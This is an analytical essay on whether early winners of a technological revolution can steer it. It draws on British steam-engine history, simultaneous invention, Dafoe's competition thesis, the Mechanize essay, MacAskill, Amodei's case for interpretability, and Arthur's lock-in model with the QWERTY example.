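# Can the early winners of a technological revolution steer it? Evidence from Napoleonic Europe, industrial Britain and AI

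## What it means to steer a technological revolution

A technological revolution is a cluster of new techniques that changes how most of an economy works, and with it politics and war. The standard example is the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century with cotton-spinning machines and steam power. Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring another. Steering such a revolution means changing its outcome in an intended direction, with lasting effect. People tend to hold one of three views on whether this is possible: that competition determines the revolution's course, that early winners can set it, or that laws and organised pressure redirect it.

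In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, argued that working on a world-changing technology does not necessarily give a person great influence over the future. Many in his audience had assumed that it did, and were drawn to AI for that reason. He asked them to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the Industrial Revolution to go well, in a way that he could foresee would still matter more than two centuries later. Garfinkel could not think of much that this man should do. Electricity, steel and the wheel also changed the world enormously, but it is hard to name anything an individual could have done early on with a lasting and foreseeably good effect. Garfinkel argued that a person needs leverage, which means finding something that could go either way and whose outcome will then persist far into the future, with foreseeably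 good or bad effects.

### Four conditions

That definition packs several demands together, and an attempt at steering can meet most of them and still fail. They are easier to use apart:

1. The outcome could have been different.
2. The actor had the means to change it.
3. The actor could foresee, at least roughly, what the change would lead to.
4. The effect lasted.

Historians call an outcome contingent if a different earlier event or choice would have changed it. The birthplace of the steam engine may be an example. Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, argues that Britain was an unlikely place for it, since French and Italian scholars had recovered the ancient texts on steam power and established that a vacuum can exist. He credits Henry VIII with changing this in the sixteenth century. The king's break with Rome freed the country from a Catholic doctrine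 that denied the vacuum, and his seizure of monastic land put it in the hands of owners keener to mine it. British miners had also failed to copy the drainage methods of Germany and Liège, so they needed a new way to pump out their flooded pits. The argument about drainage seems stronger than the one about doctrine, because Catholics in Italy and France did the work on the vacuum. Even if the whole account is right, Henry VIII did not steer the development of the steam engine, because he had no idea he was contributing to it.

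In 1780 the Englishman James Pickard patented the use of a crank and flywheel to turn the steam engine's back-and-forth stroke into rotation, which mill owners needed to drive machinery. James Watt, the Scottish engineer whose engine was the most fuel-efficient on the market, could not use the crank and had to devise a more awkward set of gears instead. The patent let Pickard change what his rivals built, and he could easily foresee that they would have to work around it. After the patent expired in 1794, Watt's firm switched to the crank, so Pickard had no lasting effect on the engine's design.

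Foresight is harder to judge. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion contrasts the French Revolution, which took almost everyone by surprise, with the Industrial Revolution, which was apparent as soon as the first factories went up in the north of England. That may be so, but people can see a large change coming without knowing what a particular act will do. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives the example of the hand-loom weavers, drawn from Friedrich Engels's account of Manchester in the 1840s. From the 1760s, the spinning jenny made yarn cheap, so demand for cloth grew and weavers' wages rose. In 1780, a well-informed friend of the weavers would have had good reason to welcome machinery. Then inventors mechanised weaving as well, and Engels found weavers working eighteen-hour days for collapsing pay.

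How long an effect must last to count as steering is partly a matter of choice. Garfinkel looked for effects lasting centuries because he was addressing people concerned with the distant future. A reasonable minimum is that the effect should outlive the actor's own power to enforce it, which Pickard's did not. The most durable effects are cases of lock-in, where an outcome has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Garfinkel's best examples are the major religions, where early choices have carried forward for thousands of years. He thought that cases lasting even hundreds of years were rare, and that cases where people could have told in advance what would be good to lock in were rarer still. A lasting effect can also be unimportant. The horsepower, which Watt's firm established as the unit for rating engines, has outlived the steam age but made little difference to most people's lives.

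### France and Britain, 1760 to 1850

The French Revolution began in 1789, when a nearly bankrupt monarchy summoned a national assembly that had not met since 1614 and then lost control of it. The deputies abolished the privileges of the nobility. In 1792 France went to war with Austria and Prussia and became a republic. Louis XVI was executed in January 1793, and the mass political killings of the Terror followed. A weak government, the Directory, ruled from 1795 until November 1799, when a general, Napoleon Bonaparte, seized power in a coup. He issued a new civil code and became emperor in 1804, and by 1810 he ruled or dominated most of Europe west of Russia. His invasion of Russia failed in 1812. A coalition forced him to abdicate in 1814, and he returned the next year but lost at Waterloo.

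British industrialisation has no such exact dates, but historians usually place it between about 1760 and 1850. The spinning jenny, which let one worker spin several threads at once, appeared in the 1760s, and Watt patented his improvement to the steam engine in 1769. Water-powered cotton mills spread from the 1770s, and some began using steam in the 1780s. Power looms displaced hand weavers mostly after the war with France ended. The first railway between two large cities, Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By 1851, about half the people of England and Wales lived in towns.

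### Early winners

Garfinkel's Englishman has no particular money or office. The puzzle looks less hopeless if he has some. An early winner is a person, group, firm or state that holds an unusual share of power or wealth early in a technological revolution because of that revolution. This definition excludes many powerful people and institutions. Parliament could decide whether a patent succeeded in the 1770s, but it was not an early winner because it owed none of its authority to steam.

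Inventors have the least power of the early winners, and some hardly benefit at all. Thomas Newcomen, a Devon ironmonger, built the first fully practical steam engine in the early 1710s, in partnership with Thomas Savery, who held a patent on an earlier and much less useful machine. After Savery died in 1715, a syndicate took over the rights and charged users as much as £350 a year. A firm has more power because it sets prices and decides whom to license. Boulton & Watt, Watt's partnership with the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton, sold engines across the country when most builders of Newcomen's type served their own district. A state with an industrial lead, such as Britain after 1815, can use tariffs, export laws and a navy. A new ruling group, such as the men who governed France after 1789, controls the state itself, but its hold is often insecure and it may use much of its power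 to keep its position.

### Five things that might be steered

"Steering the Industrial Revolution" could mean deciding whether a technology arrives, when it arrives, who leads in it, what form it takes, or who gains from it. An actor with no influence over one of these may have considerable influence over another, and in the case of the steam engine, the degree of influence was different for each.

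Nobody in 1780 could have stopped steam power from arriving. The holders of the Savery patent had overseen the building of about a hundred Newcomen engines by 1733, and in the 1760s a French engineer, Cugnot, was proposing a steam tractor to haul cannon. The outcome was less certain around 1700, but the accidents that Kitsikopoulos describes affected where the engine first appeared. They give little reason to think that a Europe with flooded mines and a working knowledge of the vacuum would never have built one.

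Scholars disagree about whether anyone could change the date, and they mostly argue about Watt. He improved the steam engine by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which saved the fuel wasted on cooling and reheating the main cylinder at every stroke. His patent, with a parliamentary extension, ran from 1769 to 1800. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, in an essay for Mises Daily, argue that it probably delayed the mass adoption of steam. They infer from the number of innovations that appeared as soon as it expired that rivals had been waiting. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, agree that engines using high-pressure steam came only after 1800, but attribute the delay to other causes, including a common belief that such engines were too dangerous. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's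 patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, found in the archives that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. Boldrin and Levine's inference from timing is weak evidence against these archival findings.

Even if the patent did delay steam power by some years, it probably had little effect on when steam raised productivity across the economy. Steam is a general-purpose technology, one that people use across many sectors, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast this kind of technology with the light bulb, which raised output per hour as people adopted it but stopped adding to growth once everyone had one. General-purpose technologies have longer-lived effects, but these can take time to appear. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam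 produced large productivity gains only after a substantial lag. Kishtainy, drawing on Crafts's work, dates them to the years after 1830. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise total productivity much, and employers had to gather workers into factories before they could get the full benefit. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, treats this as the normal pattern, with general-purpose technologies transforming economies, armies and politics gradually and in a staggered way. Early winners may therefore not live long enough to steer most of the effects. Boulton died in 1809 and Watt in 1819, before their engine had most of its effect on the British economy.

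Leadership within the industry was much easier to influence. The web history *William Symington and James Watt's Patent* recounts that an Act of Parliament of May 1775 gave Boulton and Watt the exclusive right to make and sell Watt's engines for 25 years. They dominated the trade and spent much of the 1790s in court against competitors, whom Watt called "hordes of pirates". This is compatible with Bottomley's account of reluctant litigators, since the lawsuits came late in the life of the patent. Leadership between countries was harder to influence. Early engines burned so much coal that they were profitable only where coal was cheap, as it was in much of Britain but not in France, and French ministers could do little to change that.

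Different regions chose different kinds of steam engine. After 1800 the Cornish engineers Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf developed engines that got more work from each bushel of coal by letting high-pressure steam expand in the cylinder. Cornish mine owners, who paid high prices for coal, adopted them. From 1811 the owners also sponsored a monthly report on the performance of each engine in the county, so that the best designs would spread. French manufacturers, who also paid high prices for coal, made Woolf's version their standard in the 1820s. Lancashire's mill owners kept using Watt's low-pressure engine until the late 1840s.

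Lancashire was slow to adopt high-pressure engines partly because they cost more to buy and the saving in fuel was worth less beside a coalfield. Path dependence, a process in which early events change which later outcomes are likely, also seems to have played a part. Watt, whose opinion was highly influential, had favoured low pressure, and as late as 1839 a defender of Lancashire practice dismissed the Cornish figures as gross exaggerations. Lancashire did eventually switch, which is an example of convergence, the tendency of different starting points to lead to the same outcome. The Cornish mine owners meant to spread better engines and succeeded, but if the rest of the country was already moving towards them, the owners affected when the change happened more than whether it did.

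A commenter on Garfinkel's talk suggested that AI offers more leverage than wheels or steam engines because people can build it in many ways. The contrast holds for the wheel, but steam engines also came in competing designs for half a century.

The steam engine itself did least to determine who gained. Kishtainy reports the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages in Britain stagnated in the early decades of industrialisation while output per worker rose, and that the two began to move together only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Kishtainy explains the change with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take over workers' tasks and hold wages down until new technology creates enough new tasks, such as those of engineers and machine technicians, to raise wages again. Crafts doubts that the period is a template for a general-purpose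 technology doing serious harm to workers' living standards. The dates give him some support, because wages were already stagnant decades before steam had much effect on the economy, so steam can hardly have been the main cause. Kishtainy sees the path a technology takes as a social choice, though the hand-loom weavers of 1830 had little say in it because almost none of them could vote. In his view, governments today also have tools for influencing that path that those of the early nineteenth century lacked.

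## The view that competition fixes the course

Some people think that nobody can steer a technological revolution, because any group that refuses a useful technology loses ground to groups that accept it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job, defend an unusually strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley: barriers can delay the stream, but it will still reach the bottom. They argue that people will invent much the same things, in a similar order and by similar routes, whatever anyone chooses.

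They give three reasons. Inventors often arrive at the same device independently, societies with no contact develop similar techniques, and incentives defeat attempts at restraint when a technology offers a large and quick advantage. They conclude that machines will eventually do virtually all human work, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

The claim covers whether technologies arrive and what form they take. It applies less to timing, since Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They also expect the benefits of full automation to outweigh its drawbacks, but that argument does not depend on competition.

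### Simultaneous invention

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, a lawyer for another inventor, Elisha Gray, notified the patent office of an almost identical design. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, people would still have had telephones. Barnett and colleagues give two more examples. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter's example of Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented light bulbs in 1880.

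The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled the best-known list of such cases in 1922. Each entry is a discovery or invention that more than one person claimed to have made independently. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly 2010). AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, gives the total as 148, and Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* quotes their remark that further research could extend the list considerably. The steamboat had five claimants and the electric railway six. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

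Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people make them independently, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. The English scientist Henry Cavendish, for example, left many findings unpublished at his death, and others made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. People reason similarly when they claim that another general would have replaced Napoleon.

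These lists are weaker evidence than they look. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, they show only that independent discovery can happen. Measuring how common it is would require a comprehensive set of ideas, including those that only one person had. The lists can also include discoveries made years apart, which Merton (1963) counts as multiples in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. A gap of decades suggests that the discovery was likely to come eventually, but that its timing was not fixed.

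Merton thought that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and many investigators have turned to the problem. Social needs can direct their attention, and presumably so can governments and firms that fund research. This leaves more room for steering than Barnett and colleagues allow.

They estimate from the revenue of the chip-maker Nvidia that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, first became available around 2020. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was then head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave 80,000 Hours a reason to expect such short gaps in AI. A breakthrough cannot have much effect before computing is cheap enough, and it is unlikely to come much later, because by then any doctoral student can afford to experiment. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*,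 a reply to the Mechanize essay, thinks particular choices brought AI forward by decades. Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. Cheap computing seems to explain why nobody built GPT-4 in 2010 better than it explains why someone was ready to pay for it by 2022.

Even a complete list of multiples would show only that each device was within reach, not what form it would take or how people would use it. Hall and Héroult both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passed a current through it, so the form of their process may have been as predictable as its arrival. By contrast, steam engine users in Cornwall and Lancashire preferred rival designs for decades. Use can vary even more than form. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but written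 Chinese needs thousands of characters, so setting a page in type saved much less labour than it did with an alphabet, and most printers there went on carving whole pages in wood.

Who leads can also depend on small differences. The patent office recorded Bell's telephone application as the fifth of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's design, fought Bell's company over the invention until 1879 and lost. The order of filing is part of why people remember Bell as the inventor.

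### Societies without contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples farmed with irrigation and terraces, laid out cities on grids around public squares, and had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to the eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses but has much the same design in both.

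The resemblance is strongest in broad terms. Spain also had ocean-going ships, steel and horses. A small Spanish force and its many local allies used these to bring down the Aztec empire in about two years.

Drago concentrates on the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. The Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long but had no wheeled vehicles. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago doubts this because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto their backs. The lack of animals still seems a large part of the reason, since a cart is much less useful without an ox. If so, material conditions led different places to different techniques, which is a weaker claim than that all societies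 follow one sequence.

Other techniques disappeared or never arose. Greek craftsmen in the second century BC built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and Drago notes that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, which he attributes to a lack of the kind of competition that produces them. This helps his opponents more than he seems to notice, because if societies converge where competition is strong and diverge where it is weak, then competition has most of the effect they claim.

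### How competition forces adoption

Dafoe explains most carefully how competition would fix the course of technology. His thesis, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, is that military and economic competition confines societies to a narrow range of technological paths.

He told 80,000 Hours that he agrees with critics of determinism that a new technology makes new choices possible but does not compel anyone to use it. But people need resources to sustain and spread their way of life, he argued, so they have to compete with others for land and capital, and sooner or later they face a neighbour with an army. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. In the long run, the surviving societies use the technology, whatever their members would have preferred.

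Most governments imagine what a better-armed rival could do to them and reform before they are defeated. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash. Military competition could therefore shape societies even where wars are rare. Reforming in advance also makes the thesis harder to test, because a government that adopts a technology out of fear can look much like one that adopts it out of ideology or a wish to imitate richer countries.

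Dafoe thinks that determinism holds better at large scales. Scholars who study one invention find people arguing over designs without knowing how things will turn out, and conclude that human choices matter. Those who study centuries conclude that choices matter little, because they see civilisations' energy use and travel speeds rise over long periods. Dafoe compares the first group to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones. Those scientists would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who noticed that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, even if nobody yet knew why.

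If this is right, we should expect what happened with steam, where engineers disagreed about designs for half a century and then converged on high pressure. But the large-scale patterns, such as greater energy use and faster travel, are compatible with very different laws and divisions of the gains. Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few people, and that this was one of his reasons for joining DeepMind.

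His main historical case is Japan, which tried to resist competitive pressure. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, restricted contact with foreigners and turned away from firearms. In Dafoe's version, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. This is an exaggeration, since Japan never got rid of guns entirely, but it did fall far behind in weapons. In 1853 an American officer, Commodore Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they later wanted him to stop firing, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government under the emperor set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

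The shoguns' policy lasted about two centuries, so generations of people lived under it. The shoguns could maintain it because they had ended the wars among Japan's own lords and because the sea kept other armies away. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, remarked that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Rivals without a sea between them might get some of the same freedom by agreeing to hold back, if each could check that the others complied. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though governments still respond strongly to warnings that they are losing ground to an adversary.

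China is a harder case for his thesis. It faced similar Western threats, but its economy did not change fundamentally until about three decades after the change of government in Japan. Competition may have made reform unavoidable in both countries, but it does not explain China's delay, during which Japan overtook China as the leading power in East Asia.

Competition can also work through costs alone. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that Britain's many local power stations suited its ideas of local democracy. Dafoe says they lasted until the Second World War, when they became too expensive. But in 1926 Parliament set up the board that built the national grid, so cost pressure was already strong in peacetime.

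### How fast selection works

In an invented example, societies that adopt a technology grow by 3 per cent a year and those that abstain grow by 1 per cent. The adopters start with 10 per cent of total output, so the ratio of their output to the abstainers' is 1 to 9. That ratio rises by just under 2 per cent a year (1.03/1.01).

| Years since adoption | Adopters' share of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
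| 10 | 12% |
| 30 | 17% |
| 50 | 23% |
| 100 | 44% |
| 200 | 85% |

Selection therefore has only a weak effect over decades, though a strong one over centuries. A ruler who rejected the technology and died thirty years later would have seen the adopters' share rise by only seven percentage points. The abstainers would keep getting richer, producing 2.7 times their original output after a century. They could keep their way of life unless the adopters used their greater wealth against them, which is why the military half of Dafoe's thesis matters so much. The example leaves out conquest and abstainers who change their minds, both of which would make the technology spread faster.

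The result depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the adopters grow by 3 per cent a year, they take about 112 years to reach half of total output, but at 10 per cent they take about 26. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI to raise growth so much that any country that refuses it will quickly fall far behind. If they are right about growth, a politician could feel the pressure to adopt it within a single career, which was seldom true of earlier technologies.

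### Restraint

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have sometimes chosen not to use a technology, but they think restraint fails when the technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship, but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a back door for the government. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

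Nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power is easy to give up because it has good substitutes, such as coal, gas and hydroelectric dams. They accept that cloning appears to be a real exception, but think it is weak evidence. Even a fully developed technique would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

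The answer on cloning is persuasive. In the growth example, the difference between adopters and abstainers would be close to zero for decades, so nobody would have felt any pressure yet. The answer on nuclear power explains why countries could do without it, but it also weakens the view that competition fixes the course. Politics can decide which technology a country uses when substitutes are nearly as good. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, while neighbouring Germany has closed all its own.

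Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues have narrowed their claim. They first argued that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later argued that only decisive ones are sure to. This objection seems right. He also calls their position unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology people left undeveloped must not have offered a decisive advantage. That is fair to the argument as it stands, since they never say how large or how quick an advantage has to be. They could fix this by setting a threshold in advance. A counterexample would then be a technology that passed the threshold and had no substitute, but that rivals who could have built it still left undeveloped for decades. Neither cloning nor nuclear power would qualify.

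Barnett and colleagues prefer nuclear weapons as a test, because no conventional weapon comes close to them in power. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But only nine have them today, the total number of warheads is far below its Cold War peak, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments have had considerable control over the number and use of nuclear weapons, even though they could not prevent their development.

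At times one person has held that control. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. Competition between the superpowers largely explains why the missiles and the warning system existed, but it did not determine Petrov's decision.

Drago's best example of deliberate redirection is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power before they could compete with fossil fuels, and manufacturers learned to make solar panels more cheaply as they made more of them. Dafoe is sceptical of claims that early choices decide such contests. He told 80,000 Hours that some technologies were more viable than others, and that the path people took was often the one they would have taken anyway. Wiblin described a moderate position, that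 early investment might have brought electric cars forward by five or ten years.

A change of that size would matter if timing had lasting effects, as it does for the climate, because much of the carbon dioxide that people emit in the meantime stays in the atmosphere for centuries. A thirty-year delay to the power loom would also have let many of Britain's hand-loom weavers finish their working lives before the trade collapsed. For the people alive at the time, delay can matter more than the eventual outcome, though Barnett and colleagues treat it as a minor concession.

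### Replacing workers or assisting them

For AI, Barnett and colleagues have to show that tools that assist workers are not a good substitute for machines that replace workers. They argue that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same holds for virtually every job, and that machines that replace people will therefore win in the long run.

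Drago thinks assistive tools could keep up for a long time. They have more potential customers, so their makers could learn and improve faster, as solar manufacturers did. He wants people to build them soon, while most of the public still has wages to spend on them, but he admits he cannot guarantee success. He has a stake in the outcome as a co-founder of a company that builds AI for individual users, just as Mechanize's founders have a stake in automation. On cost alone, the cleaning example seems the stronger argument. If a robot did the whole job as well for less money, a firm that kept its cleaners would be at a disadvantage however good their tools were.

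The Mechanize essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago asks why anyone should need to work for an inevitable outcome. Mechanize could reply that recruits will make full automation arrive sooner. That is consistent with its view, but it means that a fairly small number of skilled people can affect the timing.

They are also much less certain about who would gain. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed there was a two-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within a hundred years. Mechanize's founders expect people to live on investments, government support or charity instead, and they point out that rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. Once those countries no longer needed most people's work, continued redistribution would depend on who owned the machines and who could change the tax laws. Competition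 might make full automation unavoidable without determining either of these.

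## The view that early winners can set the course

People could divide the ownership of machines and write tax laws in more than one way, and whoever holds power early may be best placed to decide how. The argument is that institutions, values and technologies are easy to change while new and hard to change later.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes this argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a passage quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares history to molten glass. People can still blow society into many shapes, but at some point it may cool and set, and the result could be beautiful, deformed or shattered. MacAskill calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity". The United States Constitution is an example. Delegates drafted it in under four months in 1787, and the states had ratified eleven amendments by 1795 but have ratified only sixteen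 since.

MacAskill judges the long-term value of an event by three measures, which *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* takes from the second chapter of his book. Significance is how much better or worse the world is while the event's result lasts. Persistence is how long the result lasts. Contingency is how much the result depends on the event, which he treats as a matter of degree. He multiplies the three to get the event's value. Suppose a reformer wins a law that does the same amount of good every year for 200 years, but others would have passed it ten years later without her. Only 10 of the 200 years depend on her, so the contingency is 5 per cent and she has added ten years' worth of good.

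An accident can score highly on all three measures. The test therefore shows how much an event mattered, but it leaves out means and foresight, which are two of the conditions for steering.

The review that quotes the passage on glass calls three of MacAskill's claims contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that plasticity gives way to rigidity. The last claim is hard to reconcile with his main example, the abolition of slavery. He thinks slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. But slavery was thousands of years old when they began, so they changed an institution that had long been rigid. MacAskill could reply that opinion had become plastic again by the late eighteenth century. That may be true, but if the glass can melt again, early winners have less control over the future than the metaphor suggests. It would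 also be hard to predict when the plastic periods will come.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that the forces behind AI are too powerful for anyone to stop its progress, but that people can still change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of how they introduce AI to society. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. He agrees with Barnett and colleagues that the technology will arrive, but disagrees with them about its form.

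His main example is the timing of interpretability research, which tries to find out how AI models work inside. Developers train the models without knowing this in any detail, and Amodei wants interpretability to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful. He proposes more research, rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, and American controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He thinks the controls could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to get interpretability ready. If the United States and China reached powerful AI together, he thinks competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible. He values a lead because it would temporarily free its holder from the pressure that Dafoe describes.

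The plan requires less foresight than many attempts at steering, because understanding AI models would be useful in almost any future. The timing is a bigger problem. Amodei bet on a reliable method within five to ten years, so by 2030 at the earliest, but thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both arrived on the earliest of these dates, even a two-year lead spent entirely on interpretability would be too short. He answers that partial progress also helps. But governments would have to carry out two of his three proposals, so even the head of a leading company needs a good deal of help to steer AI.

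### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how small early events can have lasting effects. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for the left or the right side of the road. They use both at first, but each side becomes safer as more people choose it, so once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. A dog running into the road on the first day might decide which side wins, so it would be wrong to explain the result later by saying that side was better.

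Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Aircraft, for instance, improved as designers learned from flights. Compatibility can have the same effect. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a track gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines share it.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, is the standard statement of his model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each chooses whichever is worth more at that moment and keeps it for good. With invented numbers, the values might be:

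| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer A | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 5 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Users who prefer B | 5 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |

Each type prefers its own technology by 5 units at the start. If A gets 10 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 units, which cancels the other type's preference for B. If ties go to the leader, everyone chooses A from then on. B wins in the same way if it gets 10 ahead. Until one technology is 10 ahead, users follow their natural preferences, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability.

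Suppose A is 5 adopters ahead. It wins if its lead grows by 5 and loses if its lead falls by 15. Mathematicians call this problem gambler's ruin. *Gambler's Ruin* (Meyer, 2013) gives the example of a player who starts with $500, makes fair $1 bets and stops at $600 or nothing. The player's chance of reaching $600 is 500/600. By the same rule, A starts 15 steps above losing, and winning is 20 steps above losing, so A wins with probability 15/20, or 75 per cent. The rule holds because a fair game leaves the average holding unchanged. If A ends with 20 steps with probability *p* and otherwise with none, then 20*p* must equal 15.

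The contest lasts for another 75 adoptions on average. The expected length of a fair game is the initial stake times the intended profit (Meyer 2012), which here is 15 × 5. Squaring the lead gives the same answer. A lead of *d* becomes *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability, so each adoption raises its square by one on average. The square starts at 25 and must reach 100, which takes 75 adoptions on average.

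| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average further adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 60% | 96 |
| 5 | 75% | 75 |
| 8 | 90% | 36 |
| 9 | 95% | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

One extra adopter raises A's chance by five percentage points at any of these leads below 10, and has no effect once the lead reaches 10. In the model, influence therefore ends abruptly instead of fading as the lead grows. People have more influence early on because the contest is more likely to still be open.

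After lock-in, the cost of changing the outcome keeps rising. When A is 30 ahead, anyone who wanted new users to choose B would have to pay more than 10 units to each person who naturally prefers B and more than 20 to everyone else. Arthur concluded in 1983 that a government with a clear favourite should help it at the outset.

Users can also get stuck with the worse technology. Suppose each adopter adds 0.8 to B's value but still 0.5 to A's. If the first ten users happen to prefer A, everyone afterwards will choose A too. Once 100 people have adopted it, A is worth 60 to those who naturally prefer it and 55 to the others. If all 100 had adopted B instead, B would have been worth at least 85 to each of them. Each user made the best choice for themselves at the time, but had no reason to consider how it would affect later users.

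Other technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. In Arthur's model, each adopter of such a technology makes its rival more attractive, so the two split the market evenly in the end, whatever happened at the start. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from wider use eventually run out. Early events therefore have permanent effects only under certain conditions, and Arthur left open how much of the economy meets them.

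### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed when two struck in quick succession, so Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys. Remington, a gunmaker, took over production in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row. Salesmen could then impress customers by quickly typing "TYPE WRITER" from that row.

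The machine cost $125 and sold badly. David estimates that not many more than 5,000 existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival companies soon built typewriters without the metal arms, which removed the original reason for QWERTY. Some used the Ideal keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors designed it for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. This gave typists a reason to learn the layout most employers owned, and employers a reason to buy the machines most typists could use. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn how to type. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system".

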